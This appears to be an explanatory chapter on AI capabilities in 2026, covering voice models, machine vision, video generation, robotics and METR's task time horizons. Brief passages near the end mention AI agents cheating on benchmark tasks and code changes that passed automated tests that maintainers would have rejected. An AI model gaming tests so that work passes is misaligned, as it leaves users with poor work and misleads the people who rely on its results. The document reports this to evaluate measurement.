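In ordinary conversation, people's speech overlaps for 10 to 20% of the speaking time. They interrupt, finish each other's sentences and say "mm-hmm" to show they are following. Most earlier voice systems took turns instead, waiting for a silence before they replied. If a caller said "I'd like a table for, um…" and stopped to count the guests, the system might start answering.

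A full-duplex speech model listens and speaks at the same time. Moshi uses two parallel streams of audio tokens, one for the user and one for itself. In every 80-millisecond frame, it takes in the user's latest tokens and produces its own, which may encode silence, so it needs no separate rule for taking turns. It learned the timing partly from recorded phone calls that kept the two speakers on separate tracks. Its minimum delay is two frames, or 160 milliseconds.

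OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, combines a full-duplex voice model with a slower reasoning model. Many times a second, the voice model chooses whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. If someone asks which of tomorrow's trains would reach Vienna before a concert, the voice model can pass the question to the reasoning model, keep talking while that model searches, and then work the answer into the conversation.

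The reasoning model accounts for much of the gain in what ChatGPT's voice mode can do. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for OpenAI's previous voice system. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the score rose from 0.7% to 75.2%. Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1's conversation to its predecessor's 76% of the time. All these results come from OpenAI's own tests, which compared GPT-Live-1 only with the company's older product.

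Both halves of GPT-Live's design had precedents. Moshi was already full-duplex, and Nvidia built another open model, PersonaPlex, on it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni had paired a text-writing "thinker" with a speaking "talker", trained as one system. Thinking Machines Lab had combined a conversational model with a background reasoner. Because GPT-Live's two models run separately, OpenAI can upgrade the reasoner alone, which restores one advantage of the older chain. The first version used GPT-5.5 for reasoning. Two months later, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers could pair the voice model with GPT-6 Astra or another company's model.

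### What the benchmarks show

Three benchmarks test different skills. Big Bench Audio has 1,000 spoken reasoning questions on tasks such as counting objects or working out who is lying. Full-Duplex-Bench tests whether a system waits through pauses, takes its turn and copes with interruptions. τ-Voice tests whether a system can complete a customer's request over the phone. The table shows selected late-2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, with gaps where the leaderboard lists no score.

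| System | Big Bench Audio | Full-Duplex-Bench (subset) | τ-Voice 2.0 | Seconds before reply starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (2024) | 4.4% | 61.0% | – | – |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 83.3% | 93.9% | 30.4% | 0.98 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 1.34 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 0.39 |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 99.5% | – | 82.8% | 0.80 |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 99.7% | 98.9% | – | 8.83 |

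The top scores on the first two benchmarks are already close to the maximum, and high scores don't guarantee a pleasant conversation. StepAudio 3 leads on Full-Duplex-Bench but took almost nine seconds to start a reply in the speed test. Big Bench Audio's questions are spoken by 23 synthetic voices, according to *语音到语音基准测试方法论*, the Chinese version of Artificial Analysis' methodology. That makes it a weak test of how well models handle real callers on bad lines. Scores also depend on which version of a test is used. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 beat its older GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench, but the two score about the same on Artificial Analysis' subset.

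τ-Voice is harder because the system must hold a conversation and get something done. Ray and colleagues, most of them at the customer-service company Sierra, took 278 tasks from a text benchmark, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle or changing a flight. A language model plays the customer through a synthetic voice. The realistic version adds accents, street noise, dropped sound, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people in the room. A program then checks whether the company's database ended up as it should. The tasks, tools and policies are identical to those in the text version, Sierra notes, so the scores show what speech costs.

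In a March 2026 test on customer service tasks, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, while voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31–51% with clean sound and 26–38% in realistic conditions. One mistake could make a call fail. If the agent misheard a name, it couldn't verify the customer's identity, and the customer then had to spell the name out over the noise. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failures and blamed the agent, not the simulated customer, for 79–90% of them.

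Voice agents have improved quickly since then. In June the best result Artificial Analysis (2026) reported was 52.1%, and by late 2026 Phonic 1.1 had reached 82.8%. The benchmark moved to version 2.0 in between, but GPT-Realtime-2 has the same score, 39.8%, in both lists, which suggests that the rise isn't due to an easier test. GPT-Live's results are less comparable because Artificial Analysis gave it extra instructions and a differently configured caller.

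*Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Xue et al., 2026) describes a competition at ICASSP 2026, a signal-processing conference, that tested how systems handle overlapping speech. Professional actors recorded more than 100 hours of scripted dialogue for it in Chinese and English. Systems had to respond when the user interrupted, and carry on when the user only murmured agreement or spoke to someone else. Each skill counted for 40% of the score and speed for 20%. The winner scored 76.6, compared with 62.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 34.5 for Moshi. Gemini handled interruptions slightly better than the winner (79.8 against 79.3) but was much worse at carrying on when it should have (36.5 against 72.2).

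The winning system was a chain of separate programs, so single models had not made this older design obsolete. A small program that only decides when to speak can filter out noise before it reaches the language model. The fastest entry averaged 0.6 seconds but scored 55.0 because it often made the wrong decision. Background noise and extra speakers remained difficult for all kinds of system.

Long conversations are another weak point. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) used an automated examiner that booked tables, changed an order partway through and referred back to things like "the quieter one". OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, Moshi and Freeze-Omni all performed worse as the conversation went on. These are older models, and *DuplexWorld* (2026) argues that voice agents have since become capable enough to need harder tests. Its benchmark has 156 scenarios, including giving spoken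 directions to someone finding their way.

### Can a machine pass for a person by voice?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether people could tell them from humans in conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first such test of systems that both take in and produce speech.

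The researchers recruited 28 volunteers from ten countries and regions to talk with nine systems in a recording studio, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. Many prompts gave the system a role, such as the volunteer's mother hearing about a score of 60 in a maths exam. The researchers discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI. They mixed the rest with conversations between people and with scripted dialogues read by speech synthesisers.

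By 15 September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgements in an online game, deciding whether the second speaker in each recording was human. The table shows how often they answered "human".

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 30.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | not tested |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
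| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14.0% |

Li and colleagues set the pass mark at 50%, and no system came close. The scripted dialogues scored up to 37.8%, better than most of the systems, so an artificial-sounding voice can't have been the only problem.

36 graduate students rated the recordings on 18 features to find out what made the systems recognisable as machines. The systems were nearly as good as people at remembering what had been said, staying logical and pronouncing words correctly. They did worse on rhythm, stress and emotional tone, rarely said "um" or took an audible breath, and sounded too formal and too eager to please. When someone mentioned plans for five days in Korea, a typical reply might be "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" These ratings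 are weaker evidence than the judgements because three experts who knew which speakers were machines changed 29% of the ratings, and their expectations may have influenced the result.

The test was in some ways easier for the machines than a live conversation. Judges only listened to recordings and couldn't ask questions. The researchers also evened out the pauses and removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, which hid the poor timing of many systems. However, the newest systems tested dated from 2025, before GPT-Live and the other leading voice models of 2026, so the result shows that speech systems were easy to spot in 2025 but not whether they still are.

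People familiar with AI were correct 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Li and colleagues also trained a model on the 18 features, and it classified 96% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 73% for the human judges. The target of a phone fraud has a different task, which is to spot a clone of a particular person's voice.

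## How do machines see and make images and video?

Software turns sound into tokens by cutting it into slices of time, and pictures into tokens by cutting them into squares. The same transformer design can then process both. To make a picture, a network usually uses a different method, starting with random noise and removing it in stages.

### From pixels to tokens

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. A small 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels. If every pixel were a token, a single attention operation would score about 2.5 billion pairings.

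Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, avoided this by using patches of 16 by 16 pixels as tokens. For a picture of height H and width W and patches of width P, the number of tokens is

N = HW / P² = (224 × 224) / 16² = 196.

Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by trained parameters to get a vector like the one for a word. It adds a second vector that depends on the patch's position, and attention then works on patches as it does on words.

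Most earlier image networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. This design builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A transformer has to learn nearly everything about the layout of a picture from examples, including which patches are next to each other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, but with up to 300 million they did as well or better and took less compute to train.

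Smaller patches preserve more detail but require more computation. Halving their width to 8 pixels gives 784 tokens instead of 196, and 16 times as many pairs of tokens.

### Matching pictures with words

A model that processes pictures as patches must still learn to connect a picture of a dog with the word "dog". OpenAI's CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned such connections from 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. One network turns a picture into a vector, and another turns a caption into a vector. Training makes the vectors more similar when the picture and caption match and less similar when they don't. Researchers call this contrastive training.

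Suppose a training batch has only two pairs, and the networks give these invented similarity scores:

| | "a dog" | "a car" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 3 | 1 |
| Photo of a car | 2 | 2 |

Softmax turns each row into probabilities. It gives the dog photo's own caption a probability of 0.88, but the car photo's only 0.5. Applied to the columns, it gives the right photo for each caption a probability of 0.73. The errors, calculated as −ln p, are 0.13, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.31, which average 0.36. Training lowers this average by raising the scores of the two matching pairs and lowering the other two. CLIP's training did this with tens of thousands of pairs at a time.

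The trained networks can sort pictures into categories that nobody trained them on. A program compares the picture with "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a ferret" and so on, and picks the caption with the highest score. But contrastive training rewards only what helps tell captions apart. If just one caption in the batch mentions dogs, the network can match it to a photo of four dogs to the left of a sofa without registering "four" or "left". This may be one reason later models built on such networks have trouble counting.

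To answer questions about a picture, a model needs the picture and the question in the same input. In a common design, a small extra network converts the patch vectors to the length the language model uses, and they are placed among the text tokens. When the model processes "How many cups are on the table?", attention can draw on the patches that show cups. Developers then train the combined model on pictures with questions and answers. They train many newer models on several kinds of data from the start. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, pictures, sound and video in one input of up to a million tokens.

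### Making a picture out of noise

Most image generators use diffusion. Developers add random noise to existing pictures and train a network to predict the noise. Here is one training step for a single pixel, on a scale where −1 is black and 1 is white:

1. The pixel's value is 0.6. The program draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, say −0.5.
2. It mixes the two using the formula √a × pixel + √(1 − a) × noise, where a falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. With a = 0.64, the result is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.18.
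3. The network receives the whole noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise in every pixel. If it predicts −0.4 here, its squared error is 0.01, and training changes the parameters to shrink that error.

To make a new picture, the program fills the grid with pure noise and works backwards. Suppose it has reached the stage where a = 0.64, a pixel stands at 0.18 and the network again predicts noise of −0.4:

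1. The program removes the predicted noise to estimate the finished pixel: (0.18 − 0.6 × (−0.4)) / 0.8 = 0.525.
2. It mixes this estimate with a smaller share of the same noise: 0.96 × 0.525 + 0.28 × (−0.4) = 0.392.
3. It gives the slightly cleaner picture back to the network and repeats the process, often dozens of times.

Making the image in one big step would work badly. The caption "a dog" fits dogs of every colour in every pose, and the guess with the lowest squared error is roughly the average of them all, which is a blur. With small steps, the early ones settle where the dog is and the later ones fill in its fur.

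The program can strengthen the caption's influence by running the network twice, with and without the caption, and exaggerating the difference. If the network predicts −0.4 with the caption and −0.3 without it, tripling the difference gives −0.3 + 3 × (−0.1) = −0.6. Many generators also save compute by working on a compressed version of the picture. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, compressed a picture of 786,432 numbers to 16,384 and used a separate network to turn the result back into pixels.

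### What changes for video

Video contains far more data than a single image. Google's generator Veo 3 makes eight-second clips of 192 frames, each 1,280 by 720 pixels. Splitting the frames into patches of 16 by 16 pixels would give 3,600 tokens per frame and about 690,000 per clip. Video generators therefore compress across time as well as space. They also remove noise from many frames together, because a scarf might otherwise be red in one frame and orange in the next.

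Models that interpret video save tokens mainly by skipping frames. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model that could process about three hours of video within a million tokens. That is at most 93 tokens per second of video, fewer than half of what the 224-pixel picture needed. Such a model can follow the plot of a film but may miss quick movements, such as those in a card trick.

### From ImageNet to computer screens

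ImageNet was the main test of machine vision in the 2010s. A system had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and its answer counted as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 Microsoft's ResNet had cut the rate to 3.6%. A researcher who had practised on the categories got about 5% wrong, often because he didn't know the breeds, so ResNet's lower error rate was partly due to better memory of the categories. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformer reached 88.55% accuracy with only one guess allowed.

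Newer benchmarks require models to reason about pictures or act on them. The scores below come from Kellogg's (2025) transcription of Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro; Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*; *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026); and *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the ActiveVision benchmark.

| Benchmark | Typical task | People | Best model listed |
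|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Answer a university-level question about a diagram | 76–89% on the easier original | 81.0% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Find the right button in a screenshot | – | 72.7% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
| OSWorld 2.1 (part) | Complete a job on a computer desktop | about 72% on the original | 89.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| Chartography | Read a chart without tools | – | 73.4% (Fable 5.2) |
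| HumanSightBench | Count eggs or read a worn label | Three people solved every item | 65.6% in three tries (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ActiveVision | Trace a rope through a tangle | 96.1% | 10.6%, or 50.6% with code |

The fastest progress has been on computer screens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model before Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 11.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) explains that the model receives a screenshot and an instruction and must return the point to click. Small icons make this hard. If software shrinks a screenshot to a quarter of its width, a 16-pixel icon covers only a sixteenth of a patch. One remedy is to have the model pick a rough area, then look again at an enlarged view of it. The newest models also get most whole desktop jobs right, though the length of job an agent can handle also matters when it is left alone with a computer.

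How well models read charts and documents is harder to judge because the tests vary so much. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon scored within three points of that. In June, Fable 5 scored only 29.8% on a test of dense professional PDFs and 57.9% on questions about US Treasury bulletins, according to the website Agentpedia. Those scores are from two releases ago, and a wrong answer about a long document may come from bad reasoning as well as bad reading.

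Fewer human scores are available for long video. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* reports a record score on Video-MMMU, a test based on educational videos. Human experts had scored about 74% on it. Most of these videos last minutes, so the result doesn't show that a model can find one brief event in hours of security footage.

A company's choice of tests can also make its model look better than it is. Anthropic called Fable 5 the new state of the art in vision. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* tested that claim on 67 tasks with real photographs, such as spotting defects and counting objects, and Fable 5 came tenth with 50 correct. Roboflow sells vision software, so it has its own interest in the outcome, but the results of its later tests were similar. Fable 5.1 scored 72.9% at reading text and 32.8% at locating objects, where it ranked 31st of 51 models.

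### Where vision still fails

Counting is AI models' clearest visual weakness in late 2026. Su and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, collected 2,876 questions that ordinary people find easy, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Each question entered the benchmark only after three people had independently answered it correctly. GPT-6 Astra got the best score on counting, only 27.5%, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough to get credit. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, scored 10.7%.

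Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer reliably, so these scores, including GPT-6 Astra's overall 65.6%, understate how well models handle everyday visual tasks. Comparing scores between skills is more informative. On the remaining questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% at telling fine details apart, so that older weakness has shrunk a good deal. All eight models scored lowest in the category that includes counting, below even spatial understanding. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 were not among the eight.

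Some mistakes come from what a model does with a picture after taking it in. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting objects in 1,586 real photographs that contained decoys, things a careless observer might count by mistake. Frontier models got fewer than half right. A hint about how to count raised their accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points, so they could often follow the right procedure but didn't use it without the hint. More capable models often gained more from the hint, which suggests that better general reasoning doesn't by itself teach a model what people mean by "how many".

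*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found something similar inside smaller open models. Its researchers trained simple classifiers to read the count from the numbers passing through a network's layers. The right count was often present at an early stage even when the model's answer was wrong. But models made more errors when there were many objects, and they may never properly take in the information from a crowded picture.

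Zhang, Tao and colleagues used ActiveVision to test models on crowded images. Its 17 tasks include counting scattered shapes, following a rope through crossings and spotting differences between two panels. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved nine of the 85 items. Models undercounted more as the number of objects rose, and they usually lost a path within its first one or two steps. On the tasks with paired panels, models in some runs reported no difference almost every time.

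Longer reasoning hardly helped, unlike in mathematics. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum lifted its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per item. This is probably because written reasoning has to put the picture into words, whereas people can look at it again. Twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, and no short description captures them all.

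Agents can partly compensate by writing programs that crop, measure and trace. Fable 5 scored 3.5% without tools and 50.6% with them, but took about 14 minutes per item. In one maze, an agent's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the route even though it ran through the hedge. Results for single tasks are rough because each task has only five items. All these models date from mid-2026 or earlier, but GPT-6 Astra's low counting score on HumanSightBench suggests that at least one of the failures persists in a newer model.

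Guessing from the text alone was once a larger problem. A model can usually answer "What colour is the banana?" correctly without a picture. Su and colleagues filtered out such questions, and GPT-5.5 got only two of ActiveVision's 85 items right when Zhang, Tao and colleagues withheld the pictures. They also note that models now do very well on several older benchmarks designed to prevent text-only guessing. Models evidently use the picture but don't search it as thoroughly as a person would.

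### Do video generators learn how the world works?

Pictures might be a better medium than words for visual reasoning. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a video generator can work through a problem frame by frame, much as a language model does in written steps. They gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle along a maze's white path to a green circle. The tests were "zero-shot", meaning that nobody had trained the model for the task.

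The team, all at Google DeepMind, generated 18,384 videos. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds, complete symmetrical patterns and plausibly show objects floating or burning. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier. When given mazes as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, beat Veo 3 on small ones but did worse than Veo 3 on nine-by-nine ones. It generally struggled when given mazes as pictures.

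Allowing ten attempts makes the test lenient. A model with a 14% chance of solving each maze on any one attempt would also solve about 78% of them within ten, and someone would still have to pick out the correct video. In the broader survey of 62 tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues counted any success in twelve attempts as a sign of ability, and they judged the videos themselves. Rewording the instruction changed the success rate on symmetry puzzles by 40 to 64 percentage points. Some of the ability may also come from a language model that rewrites the instructions before Veo receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudokus. The mazes are better evidence of Veo's own ability, because they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve them from the picture alone.

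The case that video generators have learned physics is weaker. To predict missing parts of a video well, a network has to capture some regularities, such as that dropped things fall and that a ball hidden behind a box usually comes out the other side. But training rewards videos that resemble the examples, and a video can look right while breaking physical laws. A dropped stone falls about 19.6 metres in two seconds. A video in which it falls 15 metres in that time would look right to most viewers but would mislead an engineer. In 35 test cases, K-Dense's 2026 *Benchmarking Google's Omni Flash for Scientific Video* found that a newer generator produced superb pictures with unreliable physics, text and facts. The test is small, but it is a reason not to treat realism as a measure of understanding. Video generators have learned a useful amount about how things usually move and can solve some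 visual problems, but they have not learned laws that one can rely on in unfamiliar cases.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues made ActiveVision's pictures by drawing exact diagrams and having OpenAI's image generator, GPT-image-2, turn them into realistic scenes. People who saw only the scenes gave the answers the diagrams called for 96% of the time, so the generator had preserved nearly all the counts and connections. Models that interpret pictures still couldn't report them, so copying a tangle of ropes evidently takes a different skill from counting the ropes in it.

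### From seeing to acting

A robot has to locate objects, choose its next action and check whether the last one worked. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model built for these tasks and released in July. ER stands for embodied reasoning. The model takes in text, pictures, video and sound but produces only text, so it needs other software to move a robot's joints. To clear a table, for example, it might locate a mug, call a separate program to grasp it, and then check the camera image to see whether the mug has reached the tray. Without this check, a robot that dropped the mug would carry on with an empty hand.

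Google built the model on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, with extra training on physical tasks. General-purpose models have also improved at robotics without a special version. Anthropic reports that in its own test, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics benchmark, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A simulator can't reproduce every physical condition, such as a slippery cup or a worn gripper. Google tells users not to rely on its robotics models in healthcare, transport or other work where a malfunction could injure someone.

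## How long a task can an AI finish, and how fast is that growing?

METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's account of its research risks, measures models by the length of the tasks they complete, because a benchmark score of 85% does not show whether a model could finish an afternoon's work on its own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR's graph of these horizons is among the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, meaning that its time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

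### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates, describes how it works in practice:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, it is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
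2. Each model attempts the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and people review the passes that look like cheating.
3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Alexander Barry of METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which one can write as

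ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) each time the task doubles in length. Each doubling then halves the odds, so β is 1. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at eight hours and 4 to 1 at four hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is four hours. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon.

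Real curves can be flatter than this. Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours but its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work.

The horizon measures a task by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. The 50% success rate is an average, and results can vary widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

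### How fast have horizons grown?

In January 2026, METR revised its task set and expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks. The table shows some estimates, in minutes, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The brackets show confidence intervals, which METR gets by taking many random samples of the tasks and attempts and recalculating the horizon for each sample.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
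| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 (2025) | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 it estimated the doubling time at 3.6 months. That would raise yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to tenfold.

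The two figures cover different periods and different tasks, so they don't show that growth sped up steadily between those periods. Comparing periods on a single set of tasks is safer. On the original set, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019 onwards, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. That suggests growth became faster around 2024, although the confidence intervals for the 196-day and 165-day estimates overlap.

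The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Revising the task set cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for the period since 2024 fell to 89 days. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so it is no evidence that growth has sped up again since January.

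A statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), raises another doubt about the speed-up. It estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared that with how long people needed. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rose across tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

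GPT-4 was in that easy stretch in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it by early 2025, so some of the measured speed-up may come from the scale, but the scale can't explain the growth since then. The best horizon rose from about an hour in early 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.4 months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two end points, measured on different tasks, but it is still well below seven months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

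### Harder tasks and judgement

By May 2026 the best models succeeded at so many of the 228 tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on a new set with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the new tasks with checkable answers, publicly available models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. In coding and optimisation (improving something that already works, such as making a program run faster), they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

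The new number has its own weakness, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Paying professionals to do many week-long tasks, several times each, is slow and expensive.

METR also included tasks that a program can't score, because research depends on this kind of work. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI tests it could use, and its staff scored the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

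These results suggest that skill at checkable work carries over only partly to work that needs judgement. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, for example, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

But models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a growth rate, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in hard-to-score work to stay difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

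### How reliable are the numbers?

Until November the estimates for the best models depended on very few tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that there were too few hard tasks to set a clear upper limit on Opus 4.6's horizon. Barry found that leaving out METR's public tasks cut the model's horizon from about 12 hours to about seven. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 seemed to be good at optimisation in general, so the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate rather than cheating.

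*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later. That is a good reason not to read much into one new point on the graph, but a weaker objection to the long-run trend, because the models face mostly the same tasks. If METR's tasks happened to suit AI, the horizons of old and new models would tend to rise together. The trend also covers a far wider range than any of the intervals, with Opus 4.5's horizon about 90 times GPT-4's on the revised tasks.

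The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors probably inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

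Ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect, making horizons too short. If two out of four people finish a task in five hours each and the others give up after ten, METR would record five hours, though a typical person would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

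None of these changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. This is because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change that rate. ErnestScribbler could not test one such possible error. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them faster than skilled people in general. If so, the newest models have longer horizons than METR reports, and growth has been faster.

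The shape of the curve can also distort the estimates. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only seconds or minutes, which should almost never happen under a logistic curve. Fitting these failures flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also found a mistake in its calculations, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January estimates in the table predate that correction.

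For these reasons, "12 hours" is best read as between several hours and a day. The growth rate is more certain, at least for tasks like METR's.

### Do the results apply to real work?

Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, on the AI news site Transformer, observes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, while most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. Kwa and colleagues had found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

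An AI can also pass an automatic test without doing the job well. METR's *Notes* summarizes a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for real software projects and that passed the projects' tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

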